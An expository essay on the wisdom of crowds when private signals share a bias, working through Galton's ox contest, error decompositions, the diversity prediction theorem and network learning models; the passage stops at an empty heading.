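# Biased private signals and the wisdom of crowds: what happens when the group's average is not centred on the truth

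## What does it mean for a crowd's average to be centred on the truth?

The average of many people's separate estimates is often closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates, an observation known as the wisdom of crowds. The usual explanation is that some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors cancel. This works only if the errors balance. If most or all people err in the same direction, the average settles away from the truth, however many people take part. Economists then say that people have biased private signals, where a private signal is what a person believes about the quantity before hearing from anyone else.

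The usual example is a weight-judging competition at a 1906 cattle show in Plymouth, in south-west England, which the statistician Francis Galton (1907) described in the *Nature* article *Vox Populi*. Visitors bought a numbered card for sixpence and wrote on it their guess of what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton later borrowed the cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. The guesses were widely scattered, with one in twenty below about 1,074 pounds and one in twenty above about 1,293, but the middle guess was within 1 per cent of the true weight.

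Accounts differ on how close the crowd came to the ox's weight. Galton printed a median (the middle guess) of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. James Surowiecki, whose 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds* made the contest famous, used the mean, which he put at 1,197 in a reply to critics on Econlib (2007), one pound below the true weight. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (Laan, Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2017) reverses these two figures, giving a mean of 1,198 and a true weight of 1,197.

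*Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) established the correct figures from Galton's papers at University College London. According to the organiser's letter, the weight was 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, or 1,197 pounds. The median, the 394th of the 787 ranked guesses, was 1,208. Galton's handwritten draft had the right median but miscopied the weight as 1,198, so the stated error of 11 pounds did not match the two numbers. Someone fixing the arithmetic for print changed the median to 1,207 instead of correcting the weight. A reader named Hooker estimated the mean from the printed table at 1,196, and Galton replied in a letter, *Ballot Box* (1907), that the full set of cards gave 1,197. Karl Pearson, in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, also got 1,197, with a standard deviation of about 62 pounds.

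The ox weighed 1,197 pounds. The mean guess was also 1,197 pounds, while the median was 1,208, or 11 pounds too high. Galton preferred the median because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

### A model of one guess

The standard way to write down what happened on each card is

s_i = θ + b_i + e_i

Here θ (theta) is the true value the crowd is trying to estimate. The private signal s_i is what member i believes before hearing from others, and for now each member writes it down unchanged. The individual bias b_i is the difference between the mean of that member's signal and the truth. The noise e_i is the part of the member's error that averages to zero over repeated draws.

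Each visitor judged the ox only once, so the "repeated draws" are hypothetical. If a farmer judged the same animal on a hundred mornings and forgot his answer every night, his guesses would vary around some value of his own, say 1,150 pounds. That variation is noise, and the 47 pounds between his value and the truth is his bias. A real contest yields one guess per person, so nobody can split a single error into its two parts. In 2015 the American broadcaster NPR repeated the experiment online with photographs of a cow named Penelope, and its reporters asked Surowiecki to guess too. He said 725 pounds, as WFAE's *Weighty Issue* (2015) records, and Penelope weighed 1,355. His one guess doesn't reveal how much of that 630-pound underestimate was bias and how much was noise.

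An honest person can be biased in this sense. A butcher who learned his trade on smaller cattle, for example, can have a large b_i. When Galton called the judgments "unbiassed by passion", he was instead referring to motive, since the entrants had no side to take and a prize to win.

For the crowd, the quantity that matters is the collective bias, written b̄, which is the average of the individual biases and so the distance between the crowd's mean signal and the truth. Laan and colleagues define group bias the same way, as the mean of the distribution of opinions minus the true value. A crowd whose collective bias is zero is centred, or collectively unbiased, even if its members are biased one by one. Averaging both sides of the equation over the whole crowd shows why this matters:

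simple average = θ + b̄ + (average noise)

The simple average is the arithmetic mean, with every member's estimate weighted equally. Adding independent members shrinks the random error in the average towards zero but does not reduce the bias.

Much of the theory assumes that signals are unbiased. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), which models how populations learn with and without AI systems that aggregate beliefs, assumes s_i = θ + ε_i, where ε_i is zero-mean noise. It takes the simple average of all signals as the best available estimate and scores a population by its distance from that average. This benchmark is sensible under that assumption, but with biased signals it would itself be wrong by the average bias b̄, and a population could earn a perfect score while agreeing on a wrong answer.

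### Four crowds of ten

Suppose the truth is 100 and every signal has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20. Four crowds of ten members differ only in the value their signals centre on.

| Crowd | Means of the members' signals | Collective bias | Crowd's mean signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member unbiased | ten at 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Biases that cancel | five at 90, five at 110 | 0 | 100 |
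| Unequal biases that do not cancel | seven at 90, three at 110 | −4 | 96 |
| All members biased alike | ten at 90 | −10 | 90 |

It is hard to believe that every member of a crowd is individually unbiased. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, point out that such people would be "the ultimate experts", since their guesses would fluctuate around a value they somehow already know. There would also be little need for a crowd, because anyone wanting the answer could ask one of them repeatedly and average the replies.

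That objection is sound, but it applies only to the strong form of the assumption. In the crowd of five and five, no member has a signal centred on 100, yet the average is still centred on 100. Discussions of the subject easily confuse "each person is unbiased" with "the errors balance out", and only the second, weaker condition is necessary. The two sides don't need equal numbers. Eight members who lean 5 points high and two who lean 20 points low also make a centred crowd, because the eight contribute +40 in total and the two contribute −40. However, the weak form doesn't explain why the biases would balance, and nothing in the model makes them sum to zero.

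The crowd with seven members who lean low and three who lean high has a mean of (7 × 90 + 3 × 110) / 10 = 96, which is 4 below the truth. Each member is still biased by 10 points, as in the five-and-five crowd, but two who leaned high have been replaced by two who lean low. Whether a crowd is centred therefore depends on its mix of members, and an organiser who tests each member's accuracy but ignores the direction of the errors cannot tell whether the crowd is centred.

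Averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone in a crowd shares. If each person's guess is centred on 90, the average of ten guesses is centred on 90 too. Such a crowd is easy to produce. Reia and Fontanari cite the anchoring effect, in which an experimenter casually mentions the number 400 to one group and 800 to another before both guess how many candies are in the same jar. The two groups' averages then differ widely. Laan and colleagues describe schoolchildren who all learned from one textbook which mushrooms to avoid. Asking the whole class is about as informative as asking a few pupils, and any mistake in the book will be repeated by the class.

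Without knowing the truth, an observer cannot tell an unbiased crowd from one whose members all share the same bias. Both crowds' estimates form bell curves of the same width, one centred on 100 and the other on 90, and nothing in either curve shows whether its centre is the true value.

### Why skew is a different thing from bias

Skew and bias measure different things, although people often take a lopsided set of guesses as a sign that the crowd is off target. Bias is defined relative to the truth, which the formula for skew does not use. To calculate skew, we subtract the crowd's mean from each guess, divide by the standard deviation, cube the result, and average over the crowd. A negative skew means a longer tail of low guesses, and a positive skew means a longer tail of high ones.

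If five people guess 70, 105, 105, 110 and 110 when the truth is 100, their mean is exactly right, their median is 105, and the skew is about −1.4. Adding 10 to every guess leaves the skew unchanged but makes the mean 10 too high. The median can also be right when the mean is wrong, as with guesses of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 160, which have a median of 100 and a mean of 110.

Both arrangements occur in real data. Galton's cards had the long tail on the low side. The lowest quarter of the guesses were at least 46 pounds below the median, while the highest quarter began only 28 pounds above it. Galton called this asymmetry a "curious anomaly" and left it to the psychologists. According to Wallis, only the 353rd card in the ranking matched the true weight, so 352 people guessed too low and 434 too high. The mean was still right because the people who guessed too low missed by roughly a quarter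 more, on average, than those who guessed too high.

The reverse happened in an ETH Zürich experiment reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). When 144 participants were asked how many new immigrants had come to Zurich, their median first guess was 10,000, close to the true figure of 10,067. The mean was 26,773 because a minority guessed very large numbers. This tends to happen when guesses are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal curve and the guesses themselves are skewed to the right.

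When the mean and the median differ, at most one of them can equal the true value, so a claim that "the average" is centred on the truth is incomplete until somebody says which average. Collective bias, as defined above, concerns the mean. Both averages can also be wrong. In the seven-and-three crowd, the combined distribution of signals is almost symmetrical, with a mean of 96 and a median of about 95.7, but the true value is 100.

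Skew may still carry a hint about bias if the two have a common cause. Nash (2014) proposes one in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*. Judges start from the weight of a typical ox and adjust for what they see, such as its height or how far its ribs show, but they sometimes misread a cue. If the ox is unusually heavy, most cues point upwards, so most misreadings lower the guess. This produces a long tail of low guesses and a mean that is too low. Nash found the predicted link between skew and the error of the mean in all six sets of American economic forecasts examined, but it was statistically significant in only three. Reia and Fontanari, who separated forecasts for the current quarter from those for two and four quarters ahead, found that skew offered no information about the error. Nash also infers from the low tail in Galton's contest that the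 Plymouth ox was exceptionally heavy. The mean should then have been too low, but it was not. One contest cannot refute a tendency, but this one shows that skew alone is not enough to determine the bias.

### What a growing crowd converges on

By the law of large numbers, as a crowd takes in more independent signals, their average gets closer to the mean of the distribution they come from. The average converges on the truth only if the crowd is centred, meaning that the mean of this distribution is the truth. If members are drawn in a ratio of seven who lean low to three who lean high, for example, the average of ten thousand will almost certainly fall within half a point of 96. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) calls the conditions of independence and centring restrictive.

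The Plymouth contest had 787 independent guesses with a standard deviation of 62 pounds, so noise alone would typically push the mean about two pounds off its centre. It was therefore partly luck that the mean matched the true weight of 1,197 pounds exactly. The result does show that the collective bias was small, probably no more than four or five pounds in either direction.

NPR's cow had a far larger crowd and a worse result. The 17,205 guesses averaged 1,287 pounds, 68 pounds below the cow's real weight, according to WUSF's *17,205 People Guessed The Weight Of A Cow. Here's How They Did* (2015). An error of 5 per cent is still respectable, but noise cannot plausibly account for it. For a crowd of that size to miss by 68 pounds through ordinary chance, individual guesses would need a standard deviation of more than 4,000 pounds, about three times the cow's weight. The guesses were centred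 below the true weight, so another 17,000 from the same sort of people would not have corrected the error.

Practice may explain why the Plymouth crowd was centred on the truth and the crowd looking at photographs of a cow was not. In 1907 F. H. Perry-Coste, a Cornish reader of *Nature*, suspected that most entrants in such competitions were butchers, farmers and other cattle men who competed often, compared notes afterwards and used their last guess to correct the next. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that the wild guesses at both ends suggested amateurs, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this and proposed adding a line for "Occupation" to future cards. If Perry-Coste was right, experience had removed the Plymouth crowd's bias before the show, and its success is poor evidence about people looking at photographs of a cow.

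## How wrong is the average of a biased crowd, and does a larger crowd help?

A short calculation gives the size of the error that remains in a biased crowd's average however many people join.

### The expected error of the average

The simple average misses the truth by b̄ + ē, where b̄ is the collective bias and ē is the average of the members' noise. The square of that error is

b̄² + 2b̄ē + ē²

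Over repeated draws the first term stays at b̄², because the biases don't change, and the middle term averages to zero, because the noise does. The last term averages to the variance of ē, which takes one more step to work out. Since ē is the sum of n noise terms divided by n, its square contains n products of a member's noise with itself and n(n − 1) products of one member's noise with another's. Write V for the average noise variance and C for the average covariance between two members' noise. C is zero if the members' noise is independent, and positive if they tend to err in the same direction on the same occasion. Dividing by n² gives

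expected squared error = b̄² + V/n + (1 − 1/n) × C

As the crowd grows, V/n disappears, leaving b̄² + C as the error floor. C can be negative in a small group, but V/n + C is a variance and so cannot be negative. The expected squared error is therefore at least b̄², whatever the pattern of noise.

In the running example, the noise is independent, so C is zero. V is 20² = 400, and the collective bias is −4, so b̄² is 16. With the seven-to-three mix held fixed, the error changes with crowd size as follows.

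| Members | Squared bias | Noise (400/n) | Expected squared error | Square root, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 40 | 56 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.4 | 16.4 | 4.05 |
| No limit | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

Growing the crowd from 10 to 100 people removes almost two thirds of the expected squared error, and growing it from 100 to 1,000 removes less than a fifth of what is left. Even an infinite crowd with this bias does no better than 25 unbiased people with the same noise, whose average would have an expected squared error of 400/25 = 16.

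The same division, V/b̄², gives the number of unbiased people whose average would be as accurate as that of an infinite crowd with collective bias b̄. If the collective bias equals the standard deviation of one member's noise, that number is one. If the Plymouth crowd, with its standard deviation of 62 pounds, had a collective bias of only 4 pounds, adding more cards could not have made its average more accurate than that of about 240 equally noisy but unbiased judges.

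The table covers only crowds with exactly seven low-leaners for every three high-leaners. An organiser who picks ten people at random from a population with that ratio will sometimes get six or eight low-leaners instead of seven. This variation adds 84/n to the expected squared error, where 84 is the variance of the individual biases. For ten people, the error rises from 56 to 64.4, but it still approaches 16 as the crowd grows.

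### Errors that members share

Independent noise is a generous assumption. If the noise of any two members has a correlation of just 0.1, C is 40 and the floor rises from 16 to 56, with shared noise contributing more than the bias. Even an infinite crowd is then no more accurate than ten members with independent noise.

Members of a crowd can share an error because many of them have seen the same evidence, which the average then counts many times over. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a correction for the resulting bias, which it describes as one that does not diminish as the crowd grows. Whether the error counts towards the collective bias b̄ or the covariance C depends on whether we consider one question or many. Suppose everyone in the crowd has read the same misleading news story. On that one question, the story shifts all the signals by a fixed amount and adds to the collective bias.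 Over a hundred questions, with a different story behind each, some stories mislead upwards and others downwards, so the error shows up as covariance. It harms the average equally in both cases. Similarly, *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) argues that noise shared by the judges on a panel of reviewers or interviewers acts exactly like a shared bias.

Averaging more economic forecasts reduces the error only down to a floor. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters collects predictions from about 40 economists every quarter. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) picked random groups of different sizes from the survey's forecasts for 1968 to 2023 and compared each group's average with the outcome. For growth in the next quarter, the average of five forecasters had 84 per cent of the squared error of a single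 forecaster, and the average of fifteen had 81.5 per cent. For inflation, the figures were 66 and 61 per cent. As groups get larger, the error levels off at roughly 80 per cent for growth and 60 per cent for inflation, and five to ten forecasters get most of the available gain.

Diebold and his co-authors also proved that this shape is not peculiar to their data. For zero-mean errors with any pattern of variances and covariances, the average squared error over all groups of k members is

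(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The variance of the average of k forecasts is V/k + (1 − 1/k)C, where V is the average variance (σ²) and C is the average covariance (ρσ²). Going from k to k + 1 members therefore reduces the expected squared error by (V − C)/(k(k + 1)), so the eleventh forecaster reduces it by 1.8 per cent as much as the second did, whatever the group is forecasting. A collective bias would not change that percentage, because the squared average bias, b̄², stays the same when a member is added.

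Their formula has no term for bias because they assume that each forecaster's errors average zero. But they calculate their estimates from raw products of errors, so the measured covariance includes any lasting bias that the economists share. The floors of 80 and 60 per cent are therefore best read as b̄² and C together.

Bias and noise are easier to separate in language models than in Galton's visitors, because a model can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and collected about 350 answers per model and question. They measured errors in powers of ten. A model's average error on a question is its bias there, and the scatter around that average is its noise.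 Noise was uncorrelated between models on the same team, so C was close to zero on any one question, as the averaging argument requires. But bias accounted for a median of 91 per cent of the variance in errors across questions.

Teams of thirty copies of a model therefore cut a single copy's error by a median of 1.7 per cent, and by 5.4 per cent at best. Unbiased answers with the same size of error would have cut it by 74 to 79 per cent. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary little, but raising it in four of them changed the team's error by about 1 per cent at most.

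Replacing the mean with another kind of average doesn't solve the problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that a shared error carries over in full under any rule whose result rises by 5 when every answer rises by 5, including the median and the trimmed mean. In the running example, the median settles at about 95.7, so its error floor is about 18, slightly higher than the mean's.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong number

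As the crowd grows, the spread of individual answers affects the average less, so the usual measure of uncertainty shrinks too. Someone who collects 1,000 answers from the seven-and-three population would normally report the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. With noise of 20, the standard error is 0.63 and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 94.8 to 97.2, well below the true value of 100. An analyst who estimates the standard deviation from the answers would get 22, because the two camps have different centres, but this only widens the interval to between 94.6 and 97.4.

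As the crowd grows, the 95 per cent interval becomes less likely to contain the truth. With ten members, the interval is 25 points wide and contains the truth about nine times in ten, which is close to the claimed 95 per cent. With 100 members it contains the truth slightly less than half the time, and with 1,000 almost never. The interval correctly describes where the average of another 1,000 people of the same sort would land, but the analyst mistakes it for a range that contains the true quantity.

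Arbuzov calculates the same effect for a panel of k judges whose biases have correlation ρ. Averaging their judgements reduces the bias that varies from judge to judge only as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges would. Twelve judges with similar training, whose biases have a correlation of 0.9, count as 1.1 judges. Averaging still cuts their random noise to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel "grows more confident and stays almost as biased as one member".

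Reia and Fontanari tested 8,650 sets of forecasts from the Philadelphia survey, covering ten economic indicators, to see whether the distance between each set's mean forecast and the outcome was plausible given the standard error. If the forecasters were unbiased and independent, about 5 per cent of the sets would fail a test at the 5 per cent level, but 85 per cent failed. They conclude that a significant fraction of the forecasts are biased. This is probably true, but the test cannot establish it, because economists who predict the same quarter all miss the same surprises, and these shared errors would produce the same failures without any lasting bias. Either way, anyone who judged the reliability of the mean forecast by how closely the economists agreed would have been far too confident.

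### The diversity prediction theorem

None of this means that a biased crowd is useless, because the alternative is usually to trust one person, who has a bias and noise as well. A small piece of algebra, which the social scientist Scott Page named the diversity prediction theorem, compares the two. Take any set of guesses g_i with mean ḡ, and let G be the true value. Each member's error splits into two parts:

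g_i − G = (g_i − ḡ) + (ḡ − G)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(ḡ − G) times the average of (g_i − ḡ), and that average is zero because ḡ is the mean. This leaves

average of (g_i − G)² = average of (g_i − ḡ)² + (ḡ − G)²

or, after rearranging,

crowd's squared error = average member's squared error − diversity

where diversity is the variance of the guesses. Since a variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average of its members' squared errors, and it is smaller unless everyone gives the same answer. The proof uses no assumption about bias, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the guesses need not be independent either.

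In the running example, a member chosen at random has a bias of 10 points in one direction or the other and noise of 20, so the expected squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. With 1,000 members the expected diversity is 483.6, and subtracting it from 500 gives the 16.4 in the table. The crowd of five and five and the crowd of ten who all centre on 90 have the same individual error of 500, but their floors are 0 and 100 because the biases cancel in the first crowd but not in the second.

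A more varied crowd is not necessarily more accurate, because the members' average squared error can rise along with their diversity. Some enthusiasts have overlooked this when reading the theorem. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 94 and 98. Their average is 96, their average squared error is 20, and their diversity is 4. If two others guess 80 and 112, their diversity is 256, but their average squared error is 272 and their average is still 96. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects to Page's advocacy of diversity on this ground and describes the roles of ability and diversity as asymmetric. This is correct, because the crowd's squared error must be below 20 if the members' average squared error is, while no amount of diversity guarantees a limit on the crowd's error.

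In practice, a crowd's error tends to be larger when its forecasts are more dispersed. Reia and Fontanari found this in quarterly forecasts of American nominal GDP, where the rank correlation between dispersion and error was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four. Quarters that are hard to forecast increase both dispersion and error. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to one set of guesses and has no implication for what happens when conditions change.

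A mean that beats the average individual error does not necessarily beat most members. In one of the GDP forecasts Reia and Fontanari examined, about 85 per cent of the 39 participants came closer to the outcome than their mean did. Four forecasters missed by so much that they pulled the mean away from everyone else. Their errors also raised the average individual error, so the identity still held. Across all 8,650 sets of forecasts, the mean beat most of the participants in 67 per cent and every one of them in 1.7 per cent. When Reia and Fontanari simulated forecasters with the same spread but no bias, the mean beat most participants in 99.8 per cent of sets. They took this as evidence that the crowd's reputation rests on selective attention. That seems too harsh, since the mean beat most of the professional economists in two-thirds of the sets, but the simulation does show how much that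 reputation depends on unbiased members.

The theorem also holds for guesses that contain no knowledge. Laan and colleagues imagine estimating the year of Winston Churchill's death from 100 random numbers. The squared error of the mean will be smaller than the numbers' average squared error, even though the numbers are random. A report that a crowd "outperformed its average member" is therefore not evidence that the crowd knew anything or that its mean was near the truth.

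### Bracketing

The guarantee becomes weaker if error is measured as plain distance from the truth instead of squared distance. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call it bracketing when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 106, they miss by 10 and 6, or 8 on average, but their mean of 98 misses by only 2. If they instead guess 90 and 94, they again miss by 8 on average, but their mean of 92 also misses by 8, because both guesses are too low and their errors don't cancel.

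When all members of a crowd err on the same side of the truth, the absolute error of their simple average equals their average absolute error, whatever the size of the crowd. If every member guesses too low, for example, each one's absolute error is θ − s_i. The average of these errors is θ minus the mean guess, which is the absolute error of the simple average.

How much bias reduces bracketing depends on the noise. About 58 per cent of the members of the seven-and-three crowd guess too low, so two members chosen at random bracket the truth 49 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent in a centred crowd. Even if every signal centres on 90, pairs still bracket the truth 43 per cent of the time, because the noise is twice as large as the bias. If the noise is then cut from 20 to 5, pairs bracket the truth only 4 per cent of the time. One member misses by 10.1 points on average and an infinite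 crowd misses by 10, so averaging barely helps.

*The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*, a review chapter, explains the basic logic of crowd wisdom: independent errors are more likely to fall on both sides of the truth. Independence alone doesn't ensure this. In the last example, the members' noise is completely independent, but their estimates still nearly always fall on the same side of the truth.

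In a series of experiments, Larrick and Soll found that people often think the average of two judges' estimates is no more accurate than the average judge. This is wrong in general, because averaging reduces error whenever the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. But the belief is correct for absolute error when both judges err in the same direction, since the error of the average then equals the average of their errors.

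### When only a close answer counts

Squared error and absolute error are both convex penalties, meaning that a straight line between any two points on their graphs never passes below the curve. Each extra unit of error therefore adds at least as much penalty as the one before it. For any convex penalty, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the penalty for the average guess is no greater than the average penalty for the individual guesses. The diversity prediction theorem gives the exact gap between the two for squared error.

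Many real penalties for error are not convex. Laan and colleagues give the examples of a history test, where a pupil who dates American independence to 1770 gets the same zero as one who says 1764, and an egg, which is inedible whether it has boiled 40 minutes too long or 120. They also work through four guesses of a 180 cm man's height: 178, 180, 182 and 192 cm, which average 183 cm.

| Cost of an error | Cost of the mean guess | Average cost of one guess |
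|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 3 | 4 |
| Squared error | 9 | 38 |
| Square root of the absolute error | 1.73 | 1.57 |
| 1 if off by more than 1 cm, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

(The published figure for the squared error of one guess is 37, but the four squares add up to 152, so the mean is 38.) Under the last two error measures, picking one of the four people at random is better than averaging them, because one of the four is exactly right and averaging loses that answer.

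When an answer counts only if it is close enough to the truth, a larger biased crowd can do worse than a smaller one. Suppose that in the running example an answer succeeds only if it falls within 2 points of 100. A random member succeeds 7 per cent of the time. The average of ten members succeeds 20 per cent of the time, because it has less noise and so tends to fall nearer 96, often a little above. The average of 100 succeeds 16 per cent of the time. The average of 1,000 succeeds in fewer than one case in a thousand, because it has too little noise left to move it from 96 to within 2 points of 100. An organiser with this goal and a crowd like this would do better with 30 people than with 1,000.

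This may explain why people sometimes choose one answer instead of averaging, which looks like a mistake. Laan and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which 150 students dated 24 historical events, saw the answers of two, four or eight others, and could then revise their own. In about 70 per cent of cases, the students kept their first answer or adopted a single adviser's. Averaging all the answers would have reduced their mean absolute error, mostly by preventing very bad answers, but the students' own method produced more answers that were very close. Picking one answer is a reasonable gamble if some advisers know the date and only a near-exact answer is useful. The students were paid for accuracy, though, so whether they gambled sensibly or underrated the average depends on how steeply the payment fell with the size of the error.

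### Who should join, and when one expert is better

So far every member has had the same weight, and the alternative to the crowd has been a member picked at random. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) drop both restrictions. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected error than a single member whom somebody selects, with some members perhaps likelier to be selected than others. Let w_i be the weight of member i in the average, p_i the probability of selecting member i, and c_ij the covariance between the noise of members i and j, so that c_ii is the variance of member i's own noise. With the truth held fixed and errors squared, the crowd is wise if

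(Σ w_i b_i)² + Σ Σ w_i w_j c_ij < Σ p_i (b_i² + c_ii)

The left side is the same error decomposition with unequal weights, so it also covers a group in which some members have more influence than others. With equal weights it reduces to b̄² + V/n + (1 − 1/n)C. The right side is the expected squared error of the selected member.

If selection is uneven, the simple average can fail this test, since someone who reliably picks the best judge may beat it. Davis-Stober and colleagues prove that some set of weights, fixed in advance, always passes. One such set gives each person a weight w_i equal to p_i, their chance of selection. The diversity prediction theorem also holds for weighted averages, so this average is never worse than the selection itself.

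Their framework leads to the odd recommendation to add the judge who differs most from the people already in the crowd. In the running example, the crowd of ten has an expected squared error of 56, and an eleventh member changes it as follows.

| The eleventh member | Own expected squared error | Crowd's error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Another who leans low (mean 90, noise 20) | 500 | 57.0 |
| Unbiased (mean 100, noise 20) | 400 | 49.6 |
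| Always answers exactly 100 | 0 | 46.3 |
| Leans high (mean 110, noise 20) | 500 | 43.8 |
| Far too high (mean 140, noise 20) | 2,000 | 36.4 |

Adding one more person of the majority type makes the crowd slightly worse, even though the noise term shrinks. The most useful person to add is the least accurate, someone who is 40 points too high and so offsets the combined bias of the other ten. This person improves the average more than someone who knows the answer, because each person's estimate counts for only an eleventh of the average.

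The recommendation can make a crowd less accurate. In a centred crowd of ten, whose expected squared error is 40, the same person would raise the error to 49.6, while an ordinary unbiased recruit would lower it to 36.4. An organiser would have to know which way the crowd leans before inviting someone who leans the other way, and could then simply adjust the average instead. Whether a new member helps also depends on how wisdom is defined. Davis-Stober and colleagues measure a crowd's wisdom by the gap between individual error and crowd error. For a simple average and random selection, that gap is the diversity, so a judge with wild opinions always increases it, even when the average moves further from the truth.

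*The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (2015), which allows for biased members, shows that diversity and individual accuracy trade off linearly in the best large group. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* shows that a small group should consist mainly of the most accurate type of forecaster, but a large one should consist mainly of the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance. The decomposition explains why the best type changes with size. Suppose one type has a noise variance of 100 and a covariance of 50 between members, while the other has a variance of 400 and a covariance of 10. With three members, the expected squared error is 67 for the first type and 140 for the second. With 100 members, it is 50.5 for the first and 13.9 for the second. The second type becomes the better choice once the group has nine members.

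According to *When is a crowd wise?*, the full account of the framework, the other main finding is that a simple average has a smaller expected error than a single chosen judge, even when judgments are biased and correlated, unless somebody can pick a highly skilled judge almost every time. Two published data sets, one of them on football betting, were consistent with the theory.

The running example shows how demanding that condition is. A random member has an expected squared error of 500, and the average of 100 members has one of 20. An unbiased expert beats that average if the expert's standard deviation is below about 4.5, the square root of 20. The threshold is about 7.5 against ten members and 4 against an infinite crowd. The floor makes the crowd easier to beat, since 100 unbiased members would have an error of 4 and only an expert with a standard deviation below 2 could beat them.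 But somebody also has to find the expert. Suppose an expert with a standard deviation of 4 exists, and a wrong pick means getting an ordinary member, with an expected squared error of 500. Picking one person then beats the average of 100 only if the choice is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

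## Which theories assume that biases cancel, and what is left without that assumption?

So far, somebody has collected and averaged the crowd's answers, but most groups have no such organiser. Their members talk, pay more attention to some acquaintances than to others, and gradually settle on an opinion. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, published in 2010, showed that such a group can still find the truth if it is large and nobody has too much influence. Their result depends on every member's private signal being centred on the truth.

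### Repeated averaging over a network

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of such a conversation in 1974. Member i's first opinion is their private signal s_i. In every round, each member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions from the previous round, possibly including their own. The weight T_ij is the trust that member i places in member j. Each member's weights sum to one and never change. Trust can be one-sided, as when someone follows a celebrity who doesn't know them.

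In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, Anna averages the opinions of Ben and Carla, Ben copies Anna, and Carla copies Ben. If Anna and Ben start at 90 and Carla at 110, then Anna, Ben and Carla hold 100, 90 and 90 after one round, and 92.5, 95 and 95 after five. Their opinions converge on 94, which is below the simple average of their first opinions, 96.7.

Opinions always converge on a single value if the network meets two conditions. A chain of listening must connect every member to every other, and the lengths of the closed loops in the network must have no common divisor above 1. Two people who each adopt the other's last opinion break the second condition, and they swap opinions forever. When both conditions hold, everyone ends at

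Σ w_i s_i

where w_i is the influence weight of member i, the share of that member's first opinion in the group's final one. The influence weights sum to one and depend only on the trust weights. Anna and Ben have 0.4 each and Carla has 0.2, because only Anna listens to her, and only half the time.

In general, w_j = Σ_i w_i T_ij, so a member is influential if influential people trust them. Google's PageRank uses a similar formula to rank web pages. If all ties are mutual and everyone listens equally to all their contacts, a member's influence is proportional to their number of contacts.

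Group members in DeGroot's model don't notice when they hear the same information again through different people, a mistake economists call persuasion bias. The mistake is in how people combine opinions, so it is unrelated to the individual bias b_i and can occur even when every signal is unbiased.

### Golub and Jackson's theorem

Golub and Jackson consider a sequence of ever larger networks. They call the sequence wise if, for any margin, however small, the chance that some member's final opinion is further than that from the truth goes to zero as the networks grow. They assume that the first opinions are independent, that they lie between 0 and 1, that their variances stay above some positive minimum, and that each has a mean equal to the truth. Under these assumptions, the sequence is wise if and only if the largest influence weight goes to zero as the networks grow.

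If everyone listens equally to everyone else, one round of averaging gives them all the group's average signal. If everyone listens to one person, they all adopt that person's signal, including its noise. Between these extremes, a society fails to reach the truth, however many people join, if a group that stays small keeps getting more than some fixed level of attention from everybody, directly or through intermediaries. If ties are mutual and people listen equally to each of their contacts, the only obstacle is a member whose contacts remain a fixed fraction of all the ties in the network. Golub and Jackson conclude that there is more hope for such naive learners than earlier economists had believed.

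The proof takes only a few lines. Let X = Σ w_i s_i be the final opinion. Since the signals are independent, the variance of X is Σ w_i² v_i, where v_i is the variance of member i's signal. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1, so

Var(X) ≤ Σ w_i² ≤ w_max × Σ w_i = w_max

where w_max is the largest influence weight. (The 2009 version has σ², the assumed minimum variance, where the upper bound of 1 belongs, but the argument survives the slip.) If w_max goes to zero, so does the variance. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance that X lands far from its own mean:

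P(|X − E[X]| > ε) ≤ Var(X)/ε²

The proof first shows that the final opinion X settles on its own mean, E[X]. Golub and Jackson then replace E[X] with the truth θ. This step uses the assumption that every signal has mean θ, which gives E[X] = Σ w_i θ = θ because the weights sum to one. The converse does not need that assumption. If one member's weight stays above a fixed level as the group grows, that member's noise remains in X, so X cannot settle on a fixed value.

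Golub and Jackson add that a network that is wise for one set of signals meeting their conditions is wise for all such sets, so its structure alone determines whether it is wise. This result also depends on the signals having a common mean, because any weights that sum to one then give a weighted average with that same mean. If the means differ, the outcome depends on which members hold the weight.

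### The same assumption elsewhere

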